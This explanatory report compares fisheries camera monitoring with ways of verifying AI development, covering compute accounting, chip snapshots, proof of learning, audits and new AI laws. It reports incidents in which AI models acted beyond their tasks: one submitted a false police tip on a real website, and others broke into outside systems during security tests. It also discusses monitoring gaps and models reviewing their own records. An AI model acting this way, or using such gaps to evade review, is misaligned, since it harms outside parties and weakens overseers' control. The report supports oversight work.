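Australian tuna operators objected to being held responsible for faults beyond their control. In comments on AFMA's 2026 directions, they also said they lacked clear guidance on which faults count as minor or major, what a skipper should do after finding one, and how AFMA decides individual cases. They worried about parts and software support for their old Archipelago systems, and asked whether AFMA would grant temporary exemptions if no approved replacement was available.

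AFMA replied that operators must report any component that is damaged, displaced, disconnected or not working as intended. It will overlook small or temporary faults that do little harm to the data, but AFMA, rather than the skipper or the equipment supplier, decides which faults qualify. It also takes account of poor communications at sea when a report arrives late. It said approved replacements for the old systems were already on sale.

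AFMA has good reason to keep the decision for itself, since a skipper with something to hide could describe a serious fault as minor. It also argues that no list could cover every situation. But operators deciding whether to buy a spare camera or turn back need to know how AFMA has treated similar faults. Publishing anonymous summaries of past decisions would give them some of that guidance without promising to excuse a fixed number of failures.

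The agency could also let a vessel keep fishing but either require an observer on its next trip or review all the remaining video and limit how many hauls the vessel may make without cameras in a season. Under the US draft for the Pacific, a committee would similarly check that members can meet their monitoring duties by other means when a system fails.

A proposal in New Zealand's 2025 review of fisheries law would have let crews switch cameras off, even when nothing was wrong, while a vessel was at anchor or traveling to and from port. Chelsea McGaw of Forest & Bird told the Otago Daily Times that this would create "black spots" in the record.

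There is a reasonable privacy case for switching cameras off when crews are not fishing, because many crews live aboard. Australia's cameras already switch off between hauls. But crews can still sort and discard fish on the way home, so the New England cost estimates included skimming the video of that journey.

If winch sensors and the vessel's position turn the cameras off automatically, reviewers can use the log to check that each gap followed the rule. If the crew turn them off by hand, reviewers have to work out afterwards whether the vessel was really at anchor or in transit, and the crew can more easily pass off an illegal shutdown as a permitted one.

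## What the fishing programs suggest for automated monitoring of AI development

Fishing agencies have spent more than two decades working out who should record what happens on a vessel, who should check the record, and what to do when part of it is missing. Governments that want to know whether AI developers keep to agreed rules now face similar choices with much less experience, and many of the monitoring systems researchers have designed for AI have not been built. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fisheries monitoring with AI oversight, so this one is a first attempt.

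### What inspectors would monitor

Developers train a large AI model in much the same way as a fish detector, by adjusting numbers called weights until the model's predictions improve. The largest models have so many weights that training takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, working together for weeks or months. The amount of computing in a training run is:

operations = chips × average operations per second on each chip × seconds

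California's law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips pass that threshold in about 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can therefore work out the largest training run it could have completed.

| What to monitor | Nearest counterpart in fishing | What exists in late 2026 |
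|---|---|---|
| Location and use of chips | Satellite tracking and winch sensors | Records kept by chip makers and owners |
| Computing used in training | Fishing effort | Developers' own logs |
| Declared training runs | Logbook entries | Only proposals for checking them |
| Safety tests | Gear inspection before departure | Developers' own tests, and some by governments and outside groups |
| Incidents | Reports of protected animals | Compulsory reports in California, and in New York from 2027 |

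### Checking a training run from snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for checking that nobody uses large numbers of specialized chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained with roughly 6 × 10²³ operations and described in 2022. The 100,000 chips in the example above could repeat that training in about four hours, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated.

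The design has three parts:

- The chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
- Authorities track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock they don't know about.

The proof adapts proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. An inspector later picks an interval, repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved weights. Even if the developer is honest, the two rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance, as British Columbia's auditors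 do for fish counts. Repeating a few intervals takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original run.

Inspectors can use the snapshots to check these declarations against the hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and used 5,000 of them for a run it did not declare. If an inspector draws 50 chips at random, or one in 2,000, and retrieves their snapshots from that period, the chance that at least one comes from the undeclared run is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. British Columbia reviews one haul in ten, so it has only a 10% chance of examining any particular misreported haul. A large training run is much easier to find because it occupies many chips at once. The calculation assumes that every snapshot is genuine, which depends on the security of the chips.

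*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how countries could verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of a safety test are authentic. To check a test result, inspectors need to know that the developer tested the same model it deployed. They could compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the file of weights that change if even one weight changes. The paper also recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, and describes a stricter regime in which every frontier project would need a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

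Many of the ideal technical solutions in that paper are not yet feasible, but it suggests that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, could often substitute for them. Fishing agencies adopted cameras because they could not put enough people on boats, whereas AI monitoring may have to start with human inspectors because its equivalent of the camera is not ready.

### Rules in force and rules under discussion

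US states have so far mostly required developers to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

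*Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The European Union has stronger powers. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. Hungary has also proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

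SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The news site AiSeek reports in *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) that the government made incident reports compulsory for all AI companies on 9 October, with unclear penalties, but this report is weak evidence that so broad a rule exists.

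Three bills in Congress would add outside checks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. These evaluators are the nearest counterpart to fisheries observers. The government could also block a dangerous model and limit how fast a developer's systems gain capabilities. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations instead.

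Celeste Maloy, one of the SAFE bill's sponsors, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. That would still be quick by fisheries standards, since Australia took ten years to go from first considering cameras to requiring them.

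### Comparing developers' reports with machine logs

California therefore has something like a fishing logbook with no video to check it against. Fishing logbooks kept that way were incomplete. Reported dolphin captures rose about sixfold on New Zealand vessels after they got cameras, though some of the increase may have had other causes.

AI incident reports are likely to have gaps too, partly because a developer whose models carry out millions of tasks may not know that a task went wrong, whereas a skipper who hauls up a dolphin usually knows about it. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

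A logbook audit could be adapted to AI without much change. The developer would file an account of its training runs, safety tests and incidents for the period. An auditor would then select random portions of the machine logs and compare them with the account. The auditor would have to make the selection itself and, as in British Columbia, do so only after the developer had filed. If the logs and the account disagreed, the auditor would examine more of the logs at the developer's expense.

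Random checks would work best for large training runs, which leave traces on thousands of chips for weeks. They would work badly for rare incidents. Similarly, a 10% sample of hauls is enough to estimate how many tuna are caught but not how many albatross, because albatross are caught much less often.

### Records that nobody had examined

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

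Anthropic did not learn of the tip for more than two months, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Two days after telling the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In it, the company listed four kinds of unintended behavior, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

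A delay of that length would be normal in fishing. Tuna companies in the AGAC association can take two months to get a hard drive ashore and another month to extract the data. Fisheries scientists can usually wait, because they need totals for a season. An AI developer needs to know sooner, because the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. The developer also doesn't have to wait for a boat to return, so the delay depends mainly on when a person or software checks the logs.

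A more serious set of cases shows how hard it is to know which records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had not realized that another set of transcripts also came from tests with internet access. It found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

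In that account, preparing records for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search, which is an argument for outside review even before the outsider finds anything. Auditors also need records to be kept long enough. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, as AFMA does with most footage, it might have lost the record of the January incident before anyone found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No fishing program could examine its records on that scale, because video is slow to review, while a computer can search text quickly.

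The result still depends on how many incidents the first scan missed. With fish software, people can estimate this by watching a random sample of the video it did not flag. Here, if reviewers read a million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, the rest could still plausibly contain up to about 1,400. Finding none in the sample would therefore mostly rule out common problems. Using Claude to review Claude's records adds another weakness, because the reviewer and the model under review may fail to recognize the same things as wrong. An auditor could reduce that risk by repeating part of the review with people or a different model.

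### Tamper-evident chips

Shavit's snapshots would need chips that an inspector can trust even though the monitored company owns them, much as a fisheries inspector has to trust a camera's control box on somebody else's boat. Tamper-evident chips would need records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and automatic reports when a monitoring component stops working.

Regulators would also need to decide in advance what happens when the monitoring fails. A strict rule like Scotland's for scallop boats would be easier to justify for AI training, because a developer that pauses a run can restart from the last saved weights. But leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day would cost $4.8 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so developers would still press for exceptions for minor faults.

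### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If an assessment found an imminent risk of certain kinds of catastrophe, the evaluator would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing it.

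That condition on payment would stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. An AI regulator could re-examine a random share of each auditor's cases, much as NOAA Fisheries can check the video reviewers that New England's groundfish sectors hire. It could also assign auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't need to please companies to get work.

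Government evaluators would not need the companies' business, but they might face other pressures. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Pacific governments have a similar conflict when their officials review their own fleets.

Evaluators placed inside a company could also come under pressure from its staff, as observers have from crews. The SAFE draft would at least have them test models directly, so they would depend less than fisheries observers do on the choices of the people around them. A company might also behave differently when a resident evaluator is present. Scientists looked for this observer effect in New England fisheries. Continuous logs would help show whether a company's behavior changed.

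### The purpose of a computation

A video reviewer can usually see that a deckhand has thrown a fish overboard, even if the species is unclear. A snapshot from an AI chip is harder to interpret because it is a long list of numbers. An inspector may be able to prove that a declared training run produced those numbers and still not know what the model can do or why the company trained it. The same amount of computing could produce a model for designing medicines or one that helps people make biological weapons.

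Rules on safety cannot avoid this problem the way rules on the size of a training run do, where an inspector only has to count operations. Martino Lena argues that developers choose what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

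Fisheries have had a milder problem with disagreements about how to interpret evidence. Danish reviewers and observers assumed different weights for a full basket of cod, but they could settle the difference by weighing one. Experts who disagree about whether a test rules out a dangerous ability in an AI system have no comparable measurement. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran its tests as described without establishing whether those tests rule out the ability.

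### A few rich companies

The main economic reason for putting cameras on fishing boats, that observers cost too much relative to the catch, hardly applies to AI developers. Ten evaluators at the $1,396 a day that NOAA Fisheries once estimated for a herring observer would cost about $5.1 million a year, or about 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that New York's law covers. In British Columbia, observers would have cost about 12% of the value of the landed fish, and even the camera audit cost 3%. AI specialists earn far more than observers, but a government could pay evaluators three times the herring observer rate before their cost reached 3% of that company's revenue. It could therefore use automated monitoring to help resident evaluators without having to replace them.

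Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a regulator could examine all of their largest training runs, whereas a fisheries agency with hundreds of boats has to sample.

The small number of AI developers would create other problems. Evaluators who spend years at one company may grow close to its staff or hope to work there. Researchers would struggle to measure whether monitoring changed behavior, because there are too few similar companies to compare those with and without it, as researchers did for New Zealand's snapper longliners. Aggregating figures would also fail to keep each company's data confidential. Danish researchers can publish porpoise totals for 17 vessels without identifying any of them, but a total for two or three AI developers would let each estimate the others' figures.

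Penalties also have to be much larger. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company covered by New York's law. If an audit had a 10% chance of finding a violation, the expected fine would be $100,000, which is the cost of running 100,000 chips for half an hour at $2 an hour each. The power to block a model, which all three federal bills contain, would be a stronger deterrent. But officials may be reluctant to use it against a company that their economy or armed forces depend on, a problem the court did not have when it banned Scott Steer from fishing for ten years.

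### Trade secrets and rival governments

A rival who copied an AI model's weights could run the finished product on its own chips, whereas one who learned a fishing company's secrets from its footage would still need a boat, a crew and quota to use them. Stolen training methods could also save a competitor months of work. Logs of the public's use of a model also raise privacy concerns because they contain customers' conversations.

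Copying all the logs to a government archive, as New Zealand does with its footage, would therefore create a very attractive target for thieves. The compromise under discussion for Pacific tuna, in which auditors would leave without a copy of the video, is a better model. An AI auditor could run agreed software inside the developer's data center and take away only the results. Shavit's design would similarly let inspectors check a training run while keeping its data, settings and weights confidential. But other experts could not recheck the work, and the public would have to trust a short statement from the auditor.

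Governments are also less neutral about AI than about fishing. An agency that inspects a trawler has little use for its footage beyond enforcement and science, but an agency that inspects an AI developer might want the model for its country's armed forces or spies. Under an international agreement, the inspectors might come from a rival country. Taiwan's argument that a flag state should control the cameras on its vessels would be stronger if applied to AI, because each government could claim to be protecting national security as well as a company's privacy. If each government reviewed only its own developers, the others would have to take its word that those developers had kept to the agreement.

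### No landings to weigh

AI training has no equivalent of British Columbia's dockside count, which does not depend on the skipper or the camera. Training produces a file that can stay inside the company, and nobody can measure the file to find out how much computing went into it.

Chip sales are the closest thing to an independent total, but they measure capacity, like the number of boats in a fleet, and even that count can be disputed. Hashim and colleagues report that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren challenged Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim to have "counted every one" of the chips the company shipped to a customer called Megaspeed. The hearing followed allegations that chips had been diverted to China through Megaspeed. Electricity meters offer another check on how heavily a data center is used, but they can't show which tasks it is running.

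If the chip count is right, though, an auditor can calculate the most computation that gaps in the records could hide. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer's records explain 95% of them as training, experiments, customer service or idle time. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the unexplained 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of California's threshold. Fishing video doesn't allow a similar limit, because if 5% of a fleet's hauls are missing from it, those hauls could contain every illegal discard of the season.

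That limit loosens as companies grow. For a developer with a million chips, the same 5% gap would amount to half the threshold every month, so records would have to become more complete as data centers got bigger. The calculation also covers only the amount of computing, so a developer could account for every chip-hour and still have trained a dangerous model.
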